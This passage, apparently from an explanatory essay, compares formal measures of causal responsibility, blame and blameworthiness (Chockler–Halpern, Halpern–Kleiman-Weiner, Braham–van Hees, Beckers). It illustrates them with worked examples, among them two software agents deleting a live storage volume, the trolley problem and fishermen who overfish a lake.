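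Joe's bill can fairly rise from $30 to $100 even though he has done nothing more, because he owes the $100 only if the neighbour falls ill. If he has 100 neighbours in the same position, we expect 30 of them to catch colds, and paying each of those 30 people $100 costs $3,000. That equals the total cost of the ten extra colds the spraying caused, at $300 each.

The rise from 0.1 to 1/3 follows a general rule. Situations without the outcome contribute nothing to blame, so if we learn only that the outcome occurred, we divide the earlier figure by the outcome's earlier probability given the action. Joe's figure becomes 0.1/0.3 = 1/3. Agent A's becomes 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, because we can infer from the loss that the volume was live, but not whether B deleted it too. If A then learns that B did, the figure falls to 1/2, which is A's degree of responsibility. The marksmen's figure stays at 1/10 after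 the prisoner dies, because they all knew he would.

Halpern suggests using the earlier probabilities when Suzy is deciding whether to throw, and the later ones when she is considering her blame afterward. Blame calculated from the later probabilities seems a poor guide to how careless an agent was, since A's blame rises from 0.15 to 0.75 because of information A did not have when it chose to delete the volume.

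### What the measure leaves out

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and possible alternative actions out of their definitions, although both seem necessary for moral judgments. For example, they have no doubt that Truman, who decided to drop the atomic bombs, was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But to judge whether his decision was morally reprehensible, we would also have to consider what else he could have done and what would have followed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the measure leaves out utility, and so leaves out how much the agent would have lost by choosing an alternative.

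The test of causation depends on whether the outcome could have been different had the agent acted differently, but any alternative action counts, however terrible. Suppose the disk was almost full, and A could have spared the volume only by letting a hospital's systems crash. A's blame for the lost records would still be 0.15, and it would be the same whether A was trying to free up space or to destroy evidence.

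Beliefs provide some information about intention. Chockler and Halpern point out that a child who didn't consider it possible that pulling the trigger would kill his father can't have intended to kill him. To say more about intention, they would need a more detailed model of motivation and preferences.

### Blame and the probability of harm

A's blame of 0.15 is greater than the amount by which deleting the volume raised the probability of a loss. By A's own estimate, that probability was 0.2 if it deleted the volume and 0.1 if it held back, so deleting raised it by 0.1. The remaining 0.05 of blame comes from the case in which the volume is live and B deletes it too. A's deletion would make no difference there, but it would still be an actual cause, with degree of responsibility 1/2. In symbols, A's action raises the probability of a loss by q(1 − p), and its degree of blame is q(1 − p) +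 qp/2.

As long as we don't restrict the contingencies, the degree of blame is never lower than the rise in probability. Wherever the action would produce an outcome that the alternative would have avoided, the action is a but-for cause, so the situation adds its full probability to the agent's blame. Overdetermined outcomes can add more. Situations in which the action would prevent the outcome lower the rise in probability but don't reduce blame.

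Suppose an agent thinks a software patch has a 2% chance of destroying records that would otherwise survive and a 10% chance of saving records that would otherwise be lost. In the remaining 88% of cases, the records survive either way. A background variable determines which case holds. Installing the patch lowers the probability of a loss from 10% to 2%, yet the agent's degree of blame for a loss is 0.02. The degree for not installing it would be 0.10, so comparing the two still favours installation. But the 0.02 alone does not show that the agent made a loss less likely.

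## How to grade blame by the change in probability an agent expected

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness grades an action by how much the agent expected it to raise the probability of the outcome. The agent expected the software patch to make a loss less likely, so installing it gets a grade of 0. Leaving it out would get 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, the probability of a loss without the patch minus the probability with it.

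### The calculation

Let a be the action the agent took, a′ an alternative and φ the outcome. The calculation has five steps:

1. Find the probability of φ if the agent does a, by adding up the probabilities of the causal settings in which φ is true after the intervention A ← a.
2. Do the same for a′.
3. Subtract the second probability from the first. If the result is negative, replace it with 0.
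4. If a′ would have cost more than a, reduce the result.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every alternative and take the largest result.

In symbols, step 3 gives

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr([A ← a]φ) − Pr([A ← a′]φ)),

and step 4 gives

db_N(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N,

where c(a) is the expected cost of a, and N is a constant that the modeller chooses. The degree of blameworthiness, db_N(a, φ), is the maximum of db_N(a, a′, φ) over all the alternatives. (Chockler and Halpern also write db for their degree of blame, which is a different quantity.)

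In the deletion example, A's only alternative is to hold back. Deleting raises the probability of a loss from qp = 0.1 to q = 0.2, a difference of q(1 − p) = 0.1. If holding back costs no more than deleting, A's degree of blameworthiness equals this difference.

A's belief about B matters more here than it did for the degree of blame. If A thinks B would delete a live volume only one time in ten, A's degree of blameworthiness rises from 0.1 to 0.18, whereas its degree of blame rose only from 0.15 to 0.19. If A is certain that B will delete the volume anyway, A's degree of blameworthiness falls to 0. Because the measure takes others' behaviour as given, it also handles groups poorly, such as fishermen who each expect the rest to overfish.

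### Why costs count

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduce costs with a story about Bob, who could have saved Tom's life by giving up his own. Bob did nothing and Tom died. Doing nothing raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, the largest possible difference, but people don't usually blame someone for refusing to sacrifice their own life. The cost of an alternative can also be effort, time, danger or emotional upheaval.

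How far a cost excuses Bob depends on N, which must be greater than the highest cost of any action. Suppose dying has a cost of 100 for Bob and doing nothing has a cost of 0. His grade is then about 0.01 if N is 101, 0.5 if N is 200, and 0.9 if N is 1,000. The story gives no basis for choosing N. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation.

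N can be understood as the extra cost at which agent A would be fully excused. Suppose N = 10 and holding back costs A 2 units more than deleting, perhaps because the disk is nearly full and other work has to wait. The extra cost then reduces A's grade by one-fifth, from 0.1 to 0.1 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.08. Since N must exceed every cost in the model, an extra cost can never excuse A completely.

When A has more than one alternative, N can also change which comparison determines the grade. Suppose A could have copied the records elsewhere before deleting the volume. The company would then have kept the records whatever B did, so the difference in probability for this alternative is 0.2 instead of 0.1. Assume that deleting costs 0 units, holding back costs 2 and copying first costs 5.

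| N | Grade against holding back | Grade against copying first | A's degree of blameworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| No reduction for cost | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If N is below 8, A's grade comes from the comparison with holding back. Above 8, it comes from the comparison with copying. Two people who agree about the model, A's beliefs and every cost can therefore give A grades that differ by a factor of two or more, and disagree about what A should have done instead. Anyone who reports a degree of blameworthiness should report N and the list of alternatives with it. (The option of copying raises A's degree of blame too, from 0.15 to 0.2, and there the cost of copying makes no difference.)

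Adding an alternative that nobody would choose can raise the grade. Suppose the version where A could only delete or hold back also included the option of shutting down the whole storage system, at a cost of 50 units. N would then have to be more than 50. If N were 51, the grade against holding back would rise from 0.08 to 0.096, although neither deleting nor holding back had changed. Modellers can avoid this by leaving out extreme options, but deciding which options are too extreme requires another judgment.

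### Whose costs, and which ones

The modeller also decides which variables count as costs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require only that the chosen variables never make an action look better, and that leaving any of them out never raises its cost. The conference version of their paper defines an action's cost as the size of the negative utility it produces through these variables in a single setting. The full version instead defines it as the drop in utility when these variables take the values the action would give them, averaged over all the settings the agent considers possible. The full version suits an agent that is unsure what an action will cost.

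The utility function in both versions represents the agent's own preferences. This is reasonable for Bob, who would lose his life, but awkward for a software agent. If A's training had given it a strong preference for finishing clean-up jobs, holding back might lower its utility by 8 units, and with N = 10 its grade would fall to 0.02. A company would be unlikely to accept that preference as an excuse. The company could instead measure the loss from holding back by its own values, including the price of extra storage and the delay to other work, but this departs from the definition.

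### One outcome at a time

In the lever example, with six people at risk, leaving the lever alone raises the probability of the sixth person's death from 0.2 to 1. If pulling the lever requires no sacrifice, the agent's grade of blame is 0.8 for that death and 0 for each of the other five. A better alternative increases an agent's blame for an outcome only if it would have made that outcome less likely.

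The grade therefore depends on how the outcome is worded. It is again 0.8 for "all six die" but 0 for "someone dies". Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think that grading outcomes separately fits legal practice, since a prosecutor deciding on charges considers which outcomes the defendant is blameworthy for.

The formula is meant for bad outcomes. If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, the formula gives Bob a grade of 1 for Tom's survival, because he could have shot him. For praise, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead compare an action with a default, such as doing nothing, and require the agent to have intended the outcome. They also give more credit for costly actions. (They meant to keep the resulting grade at or below 1, but their formula doesn't. Suppose an action raises the probability of a good outcome by 0.5, costs 2 units more than the default, and no cheaper action does as well. If their constant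 for praise is 10, the grade is 0.5 + 0.5 × 12/10 = 1.1.)

### Causation and intention

The five steps don't test whether the action was an actual cause of anything. If the volume had turned out not to be live, A's degree of blameworthiness would still be 0.1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as three components of moral responsibility, and keep them separate because it isn't clear how to combine them.

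Later papers sometimes fail to distinguish clearly between the first two. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) says blameworthiness is defined in terms of actual causality. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes it as the expected value of an actual-causation quantity. That description fits Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame better. If it applied to blameworthiness, installing the software patch would get a grade of at least 0.02, the probability that the patch causes a loss, instead of 0.

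Intention needs a separate definition. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. Formally, we fix the relevant variables at the values the action would give them and check whether some alternative would then have at least as much expected utility as the action. The outcome must also be the best of those the agent thought the action might produce.

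In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. If the bystander pulls the lever, the man's probability of dying rises from 0 to 1, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the bystander "fully blameworthy" for the death. But the bystander did not intend the death, since he would have pulled the lever even if the man would have survived.

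The grade is 1 only because the cost of doing nothing leaves out the five deaths. If each death counted as one unit of cost, doing nothing would cost 4 units more than pulling the lever, and with N = 6 the grade would be 1/3. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that some people would not blame someone who killed one person to save five. They also concede that what they call "blameworthy" may be closer to what others call "responsible".

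### Computing the grade

The calculation doesn't test for actual causation, so it avoids the search through contingencies that makes the degree of responsibility so hard to compute. For each action, we solve the equations once in every causal setting and add up the probabilities of the settings where the outcome occurs. This takes time polynomial in the number of settings and the number of actions. But an agent that is unsure of thirty independent yes-or-no facts has more than a billion settings to consider, and each one needs a probability.

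Hammond and Belle (2021), in *Learning tractable probabilistic models for moral responsibility and blame*, learn the probabilities from records of past decisions. Each record gives the circumstances, the choices and, where available, the outcomes. Their program stores what it learns as a probabilistic sentential decision diagram, a branching structure that assigns probability 0 to logically impossible combinations. Looking up a single probability takes time proportional to the size of the diagram. A grade requires a sum of many such probabilities, and in the worst case the number of terms doubles with each new yes-or-no variable. In their three experiments, logical constraints removed most of the terms:

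| Experiment | Data points | Yes-or-no variables | Conceivable combinations | Combinations left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lung cancer | 100,000 | 12 | 4,096 | 52 |
| Teamwork | 7,446 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 4,800 |
| Trolley problems | 360 | 23 | 8,388,608 | 180 |

The records show how often an outcome followed a choice, whereas the definition needs the probability of the outcome under an intervention. To estimate that probability, the program compares choices made in the same circumstances and then averages over the circumstances. This works only if the records include whatever influenced both the choice and the outcome. In Hammond and Belle's example, Alfred is deciding whether to go back for his umbrella on the way to work. If seeing the bus approach affects both his decision and whether he is late, and the records don't mention the bus, the estimate can be wrong. The same error could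 arise with an AI agent's log. Suppose A mostly deletes volumes that an engineer has told it are dead. If the log leaves out what the engineer said, deletion will look safer than it is.

Hammond and Belle also use a broader notion of cost. Suppose Alfred gives rain a probability of 0.5 and expects going back for his umbrella to raise his probability of being late from 0 to 0.5. Being on time is worth 2 units to him and staying dry is worth 3. Leaving the umbrella behind would lower his expected utility from 4 to 3.5, a cost of 0.5, so with N = 2 his grade for being late is 0.5 × (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.375.

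That calculation counts the lateness twice, once as the outcome and again as part of the cost. Leaving the umbrella behind adds 1.5 units of expected cost from wetness and removes 1 unit of expected cost from lateness, and Hammond and Belle use the net figure of 0.5. This breaks Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule that leaving out a cost variable must never raise an action's calculated cost. If wetness is the only cost, Alfred's grade falls to 0.5 × (2 − 1.5)/2 = 0.125, a third of the published grade.

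### What the experiments found

Hammond and Belle generated the lung-cancer data from a published model of how to choose tests and treatments. Their grades are sensible. A doctor who skips a mediastinoscopy, a surgical examination of the chest, gets a blame grade of 0 for a death during diagnosis, because the procedure could only have added to the risk. A doctor who gives the wrong treatment to a patient whose cancer has not spread to the central chest gets 0.013 if they relied on a CT scan alone and 0.000 if they relied on a mediastinoscopy alone, because the scan produces more false positives.

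The program needs utilities to calculate costs, and it learns them by assuming that people choose an option in proportion to its expected utility. The teamwork data, from a game in which more than 1,000 people assigned tasks to virtual workers, allowed a check on this assumption. In an earlier version of the paper, *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (2018), Hammond and Belle compared how often players used each strategy with how happy they said they were afterward, and found no obvious positive correlation. Hammond and Belle kept the assumption, suggesting that players might not know which strategies worked, might misreport them, or might have little influence on the result. These explanations are possible, but the data don't support learning costs this way.

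Hammond and Belle surveyed people about who should live or die in trolley problems. Participants could do nothing, flip a switch that works with probability 0.6, push whoever was on the side track in front of the trolley, or jump in front of it themselves and save everyone else. In one case, with five people on the main track and one on the side track, someone who flips the switch gets a grade of 0.307 for the deaths of the five, even though doing nothing would have killed them for certain. This is because the grade compares flipping the switch with jumping. The switch fails four times in ten, so the difference in probability is about 0.4, and the cost of dying reduces the grade by only about a quarter. That discount is small for someone in Bob's position, especially as N was only 10% above the lowest value Hammond and Belle allow. It is small partly because their net costs offset the life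 lost by jumping with the lives it saves.

In another case, a hundred people are on the main track, and it is uncertain whether the people on the side track are the participant's family. As the probability that they are rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the grade for killing them by flipping the switch rises from 0.264 to 0.554. Hammond and Belle expected it to roughly double. But both grades are too high under the survey's rules. The switch works six times in ten, so flipping it can raise the probability of the family's death by at most 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 at the lower probability and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 at the higher one, and the grade can't be greater than that rise. With only 360 data points, the program's estimate of how often the switch works may be wrong.

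Hammond and Belle acknowledge that they have no measure of whether a grade is correct. They check only that it is 0 where it should be and that it changes in the expected direction. The switch example passes the second check even though its numbers are about 50% too high.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin apply blameworthiness to the decision to use an AI system. They replace the reduction involving N with any function of the two expected costs whose value is above 0 and at most 1, but they report no reduction for cost in their case studies. One study compares a system that refers uncertain chest X-rays to a doctor with a doctor working alone, using a stronger image-recognition model in place of the doctor. The F1 score, which combines the rates of missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.896 to 0.831, and they treat this drop of 0.065 as the degree of blameworthiness. In the other study, GPT-4 replaced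 one of two essay graders. The combined grades had an agreement score of 0.478 with the reference grades, and the reported blameworthiness is 0.522, the shortfall from a perfect score of 1. Neither figure is a difference between two probabilities of the same outcome, so neither can be compared with agent A's 0.1.

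## How to grade an agent who expected the harm to happen anyway

Suppose agent A knows that the storage volume is live and is certain that B is about to delete it. A deletes it anyway. A expects the company to lose its records whatever A does, so A's degree of blameworthiness is 0, although its degree of blame is still 1/2. At the base values, the two measures were 0.1 and 0.15, but here A is to blame by only one of them.

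Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, discuss the same problem using two snipers who shoot the same victim at the same time, when either could have killed him alone. If each sniper thinks the other might not fire, then by his own estimate he raises the victim's probability of dying, so he is blameworthy to some degree. If each is certain that the other will fire, both have a degree of blameworthiness of 0.

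### The defence that certainty is rare

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this consequence. They defend it with a case that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Black wants Jones to kill Smith. Jones poisons Smith of his own accord, and Smith dies. If Jones hadn't done so, Black would have given him a gun and persuaded him to shoot Smith. Frankfurt's case challenges the principle that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. (The principle still has defenders. In a weaker version that van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, argues for, there need only have been some occasion on which the person could have acted otherwise.)

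Jones's degree of blameworthiness depends on what he believes about Black. If he has never heard of Black, he thinks Smith's death depends entirely on the poison, and his grade is 1, leaving costs aside. If he thinks Black has a 70% chance of succeeding, his grade is 0.3. If he is certain that Black would succeed, his grade is 0, even though he intends to kill Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable because they treat intention separately, so Jones can still be judged for his intention.

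The degree of blame gives the opposite answer. Black never actually intervened, and if we hold that fact fixed, Smith dies only if Jones poisons him. The poisoning is therefore pivotal without any change to the facts, so Jones's degree of blame is 1 however sure he is that Black would have intervened.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a more realistic version. An army has decided to put Smith in power whatever the voters choose, and Jones, who is free to vote either way, votes for him. If the army is certain to succeed, they think Jones should get a grade of 0 for Smith's victory. But they add that nobody could be certain of this, so in practice Jones's grade would be low but not 0.

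A grade of 0 is easier to accept in the election partly because voting for someone isn't normally wrong, whereas poisoning someone is. The rarity of certainty is also a weaker defense than it seems, because the grade is already tiny when the agent is nearly certain. If each sniper assigns a probability of 0.99 to the other firing, each gets a grade of 0.01 for a killing that both chose to carry out. A software agent may also come closer to certainty than a person usually does. For example, agent A might be able to see B's deletion request in a queue of jobs waiting to run.

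### The objection that nobody is responsible

Beckers combines the components of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account into a test of whether someone is responsible, which they never do themselves. On his version of their account, an agent is responsible for an outcome if the agent's action caused it and, by the agent's own estimate, some alternative would have made it less likely.

He applies this to two assassins, one slightly faster than the other. The faster one's bullet kills the victim, who collapses, so the other bullet misses. If the faster assassin was certain that the other would shoot, he didn't think his shot made the death any more likely, so he isn't responsible. The slower one isn't responsible either, because his shot didn't cause the death. Beckers calls this an "unacceptable result", and suggests imagining a highly trained firing squad of ten if such certainty seems unrealistic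 for two assassins. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use the term "responsibility void" for an outcome that people's interactions produce but for which no one is responsible.

Whether this objection is decisive depends on what the grade is for. A grade of 0 accurately measures how much difference each assassin expected to make, but it is unacceptable if we also use it to decide whether anyone should be held accountable for the death.

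### Minimising the probability of being a cause

Braham and van Hees get around the problem by asking whether the agent could have avoided being a cause of the outcome, even if the outcome itself was unavoidable. On their account, people are responsible for an outcome if they chose their conduct autonomously, that conduct was a causal factor in the outcome, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

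Their test of causation is Wright's NESS test, which stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Suppose three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two could have managed it. No single walker was needed, given the other two. But any two of them form a sufficient set, and both members are necessary for that set to be sufficient, so all three walkers are causes of the rescue.

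Braham and van Hees decide whether someone could have done otherwise by comparing the "avoidance potential" of the available strategies. In their 2009 draft, this is the number of situations in which a strategy would not be a causal factor, counting only situations that could arise if the other people acted rationally on their own preferences. Suppose the second sniper prefers to shoot whatever the first one does. Then the only situation that counts is the one in which the second sniper shoots. In that situation, the first sniper is a cause of the death only if he shoots too, so shooting has an avoidance potential of 0 and holding fire has 1. If he shoots, he is responsible for the death, although he couldn't have prevented it.

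An alternative counts only if we can reasonably demand it of the agent. Suppose a driver hands over his car to a carjacker who threatens to kill him, and the carjacker uses it in a bank robbery that injures people. The driver could have avoided contributing by refusing, but nobody could reasonably ask him to, so he isn't responsible. This yes-or-no judgment replaces the gradual reduction for cost in the degree of blameworthiness, so we have to decide which alternatives are reasonable instead of choosing N.

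Beckers restates the comparison using probabilities, so that an agent fails the test if some alternative had a lower probability of causing the outcome. Braham and van Hees don't assign degrees, but Beckers points out that the obvious grade would be the rise in the probability of causing the outcome. For agent A, this rise is q, the probability that the volume is live, because A's deletion causes the loss whenever the volume is live and holding back never does. A's beliefs about B therefore don't affect the grade.

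### The bomb with two switches

Beckers argues that minimising the probability of being a cause is the wrong test when it conflicts with minimising the probability of the harm. In his example, two assassins each control one switch on a bomb with three detonators:

- Detonator 1 works if only the first switch is on.
- Detonator 2 works if only the second switch is on.
- Detonator 3 works whenever the first switch is on.

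The second assassin believes there is a 0.6 probability that the first will turn on his switch. The second turns on his own switch, which guarantees an explosion. The first leaves his off, and detonator 2 sets off the bomb.

| Second assassin's choice | Probability of an explosion | Probability that his choice causes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns his switch on | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leaves his switch off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

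If both switches are on, detonator 3 sets off the bomb and the second switch contributes nothing. Turning on the second switch therefore causes the explosion only if the first is off, which has probability 0.4. If the second switch is off and the first is on, detonators 1 and 3 both work. Detonator 1 needs the second switch to be off, so leaving that switch off has a 0.6 probability of being a cause. The second assassin has therefore minimised his probability of causing the explosion by guaranteeing it. The rule would excuse him, although the bomb would not have exploded if he had left his switch off.

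The objection to Braham and van Hees's condition works only if the causal model includes the detonators. In the games they use, people's choices determine the outcome directly, so the wiring would reduce to the rule that the bomb explodes if either switch is on. Turning on the second switch would then always count as a cause and leaving it off never would, so the second assassin would be responsible.

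But some cases need that detail. Braham and van Hees describe an assassin who poisons a victim in the morning and a second who plans to shoot the victim in the afternoon only if the first hasn't used the poison. The second assassin never shoots, but his strategy guaranteed the death, so it counts as a cause under the NESS test. Braham and van Hees concede that this is counterintuitive and leave the problem for another time.

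### The counterfactual NESS test

To handle indirect causes, Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, expresses Wright's test in structural causal models. X = x is a direct NESS cause of Y = y if there is some set of other facts, W = w, such that:

- X = x, W = w and Y = y are all true in the actual setting.
- X = x and W = w are together sufficient for Y = y, meaning that they guarantee it whatever values the remaining variables take.
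- W = w is not sufficient by itself.

A NESS cause is the start of a chain in which each event is a direct NESS cause of the next. X = x passes the counterfactual NESS test (CNESS) if it is a NESS cause of the outcome along some path and X has another value that would not have been a NESS cause of the outcome along that path, or along any path made up only of variables on it.

In an example that Beckers takes from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, a trainee assassin shoots a victim, and his supervisor would have fired if the trainee had lost his nerve. The trainee's shot is a direct NESS cause of the death, but his not firing would also have been a NESS cause, because it would have led the supervisor to fire. For that reason, the shot didn't count as a cause under an earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens. It does count under CNESS, which also takes the path into account.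 The shot leads to the death directly, while not firing would have led to it through the supervisor.

The comparison also helps when the trainee doesn't fire and the supervisor does. The plain NESS test counts the trainee's restraint as a cause of the death, because it led the supervisor to shoot. CNESS doesn't, because if the trainee had fired, he would have caused the death by a shorter path with no new variables on it. Beckers calls the plain test's similar result for his two assassins absurd.

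His argument against the modified Halpern–Pearl test uses a variant of the prisoner and loaded gun example, in which the third man fires his own gun only because the second doesn't fire the loaded one. Loading the gun still had nothing to do with the death, but the modified test now makes it part of a cause. If the first man hadn't loaded the gun and the second had tried to fire it, the third would not have fired and the prisoner would have lived. Changing either fact alone would not have saved him, so the test treats the two together as a cause. Under the 1/n rule, the loader's degree of responsibility rises from 0 to 1/2.

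CNESS does not count loading the gun as a cause of the death in either version. The third man's shot is sufficient for the death, and because the second man doesn't fire, no sufficient set needs the loaded gun. Beckers shows that Halpern and Pearl's 2005 test also gives the wrong answer for equations with this structure. Unlike the modified test, CNESS counts the obedient gang member's shot as a cause. In the deletion example, it counts both A's and B's deletions as causes.

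### The combined rule

Beckers combines the two conditions but gives priority to the probability of the harm. An agent who does a is responsible for an outcome φ if a was a CNESS cause of φ and, by the agent's own estimate, there was an alternative a′ that either

1. made φ less likely than a did, or
2. made φ exactly as likely, but was less likely to cause it.

The second assassin at the bomb is responsible under the first clause because leaving his switch off would have lowered the probability of an explosion. A sniper who is certain that the other sniper will fire is responsible under the second clause because he can avoid causing the death, even though he can't make it less likely.

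To calculate a degree, we find the alternatives with the lowest probability of φ and choose the one among them that is least likely to cause it. Call this a″, and let C(a) be the probability that a would cause φ if the agent did it. For an agent who is responsible, the degree is

d = Pr([A ← a]φ) − Pr([A ← a″]φ) + α × max(0, C(a) − C(a″)).

The degree of responsibility is 0 for an agent who isn't responsible. Beckers doesn't recommend a value for the weight α, which sets how much the probability of causing the harm matters compared with the probability of the harm itself.

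For the second assassin, the probability of an explosion rises by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. His probability of causing it falls, so the other term is 0 and his degree of responsibility is 0.4 for every α. His degrees of blame and blameworthiness (ignoring costs) are also 0.4.

The formula has no reduction for cost, because Beckers treats responsibility as a precondition for blame and leaves costs to a later theory of blame. It also requires the action to have actually caused the outcome, so it can't grade near misses, as the other two measures can.

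### Comparing the grades for the deletion

For agent A, deleting the volume raises the probability of a loss by q(1 − p) and the probability of causing a loss by q. Beckers's degree is therefore q(1 − p) + αq. The degree of blame, q(1 − p) + qp/2, has the same first term, but its second term covers only cases in which B also deletes the volume.

In the following table, A knows the volume is live (q = 1), holding back has no extra cost, and α is 0.5.

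| Probability A gives to B deleting | Degree of blame | Degree of blameworthiness | Rise in the probability of causing the loss | Beckers's degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The scale in the last column goes up to 1 + α, or 1.5, so the 0.5 in the bottom row is a third of the maximum. Dividing the column by 1.5 gives 1, 0.67, 0.4 and 0.33. When A is certain about B, its degree before rescaling is α, so the modeller sets the grade by choosing α, and the causal model determines only whether A gets it.

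If we set α to 1 and halve the result, Beckers's degree becomes q(1 − p/2), which is the degree of blame. They match only because there are two agents. If ten marksmen all fire live rounds, each certain that the others will fire, each has a degree of blameworthiness of 0 and a degree of blame of 1/10, because nine others would have to hold back before his shot became decisive. Beckers's formula gives each marksman α, no matter how many others fire with him.

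All three measures give a higher grade to an agent who expects to act alone. Beckers imagines two assassins who shoot at the same moment, one known to be reliable and the other known to hesitate. Suppose that, based on these reputations, the reliable assassin thinks his partner will shoot with probability 0.1, and the hesitant one thinks his partner will shoot with probability 0.9. With α = 0.5, the reliable assassin's degree is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and the hesitant one's is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The reliable assassin gets the higher grade because his partner is unreliable, which may sound odd. Beckers cites experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado in which people's judgments went the same way.

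### A sudden drop to zero

The second clause of Beckers's rule applies only if the two probabilities are exactly equal, which makes the grade unstable. Suppose B is now a standby agent that deletes the volume only if A doesn't. A knows this and knows the volume is live. A deletes it, and the company loses its records. The next table, again with α = 0.5, shows how A's grades change when A believes one agent's deletion request is very slightly more reliable than the other's.

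| What A believes | Change in the probability of a loss if A deletes | Degree of blame | Degree of blameworthiness | Beckers's degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B's request fails once in 1,000 times | +0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.501 |
| Neither request ever fails | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A's request fails once in 1,000 times | −0.001 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, A believes that deleting the volume makes a loss very slightly less likely than leaving the job to B. A has no alternative that would make a loss less likely, so it isn't responsible and its grade drops from 0.5 to 0. The other two measures barely change. An assassin could escape responsibility in the same way by believing that his backup was a slightly better shot.

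The drop comes from a principle that makes sense when the two probabilities differ more. Beckers's rule correctly gives a grade of 0 to the software patch that cut the probability of a loss from 10% to 2%, even if the patch turns out to destroy records. But nobody can estimate an agent's beliefs to within a thousandth, so when the two probabilities are close, we can't tell from the evidence whether the grade should be 0 or about α.

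Treating nearly equal probabilities as equal would only move the drop to the edge of whatever margin we chose. We could instead let the first term of the formula go below 0, so that a small reduction in risk would lower the grade slightly. A would then get about 0.498 in the bottom row. But an agent that cut the probability of a harm from 1 to 0.7 could still get a positive grade for being the one to cause it, and the probability of the harm would no longer take priority.

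### Which judgments favour which measure

Anyone who thinks the army's plan makes Jones's vote irrelevant to Smith's victory should prefer the degree of blameworthiness. This measure also suits a company that wants to know how much extra risk A knowingly added, as long as the company doesn't take a score of 0 to mean that A behaved acceptably.

Those who think both snipers are responsible for the death need a measure that stays above 0 when each is certain that the other will kill the victim. The degree of blame does this, but it shrinks as more people take part. Beckers's degree better suits those who think a marksman in a squad of ten has no more excuse than one of two snipers. It also fits the judgment that an agent shouldn't be graded down for choosing the safest option available. The degree of blame violates that judgment by giving the software patch 0.02. The bomb example is a reason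 not to rely only on the probability of causing the harm.

For agent A, reporting the two parts of Beckers's formula separately is more informative than adding them. If A knows that the volume is live and is certain that B will delete it, deleting raises the probability of a loss by 0 and the probability that A causes it by 1. If A is certain that B will not delete it, deleting raises both probabilities by 1. Reporting the two figures separately also avoids having to choose α, and neither figure jumps when A's beliefs about the two agents' reliability change by a thousandth.

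## How to grade several agents who acted together

The two agents that deleted the storage volume each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. These degrees add up to 1 only by coincidence, because degrees of responsibility are not shares of a whole. In the 6–5 election the winning voters' degrees add up to 6, and in the 11–0 election they add up to 11/6.

Suppose three agents each send one deletion request, and the storage system deletes a volume once it receives two. Each request becomes decisive if one of the other agents holds back, so each agent has degree 1/2 and the total is 3/2. An equal division would give each agent 1/3. In general, if n agents all act and m of them would have been enough, n − m of the others must hold back before one agent's action is decisive. Each agent's degree is then 1/(n − m + 1), and the degrees add up to 1 only if any one agent could have caused the harm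 alone.

### The overfishing problem

The agents' individual degrees of blameworthiness often add up to far too little. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) imagine 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish whatever he does, so he overfishes too, and the fish die.

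One fisherman's choice changes the outcome only if exactly nine of the other 99 overfish. If he thinks each of them will independently overfish with probability 0.2, the chance of exactly nine is about 0.0017. That is his degree of blameworthiness, assuming he would lose nothing by holding back. An equal share of the blame would be 0.01, about six times as much. The grades of all 100 men add up to only 0.17. If the probability is 0.5 instead of 0.2, each grade is effectively 0.

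We can't fix this by replacing the fishermen's beliefs with more reasonable ones, because their predictions were correct. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed the problem in their own paper and pointed out that the fishermen, viewed as a single agent, could have limited their catch, so the group's degree of blameworthiness is close to 1. They thought Chockler and Halpern's measures might help divide that blameworthiness among the men but left the details to further research.

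### How to grade the group

The harder it would have been for the fishermen to coordinate, the less we should blame them as a group. If no two of them speak the same language, they have an excuse that neighbours who meet every evening do not. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore treat the cost of coordinating the same way as the cost of an individual's alternative.

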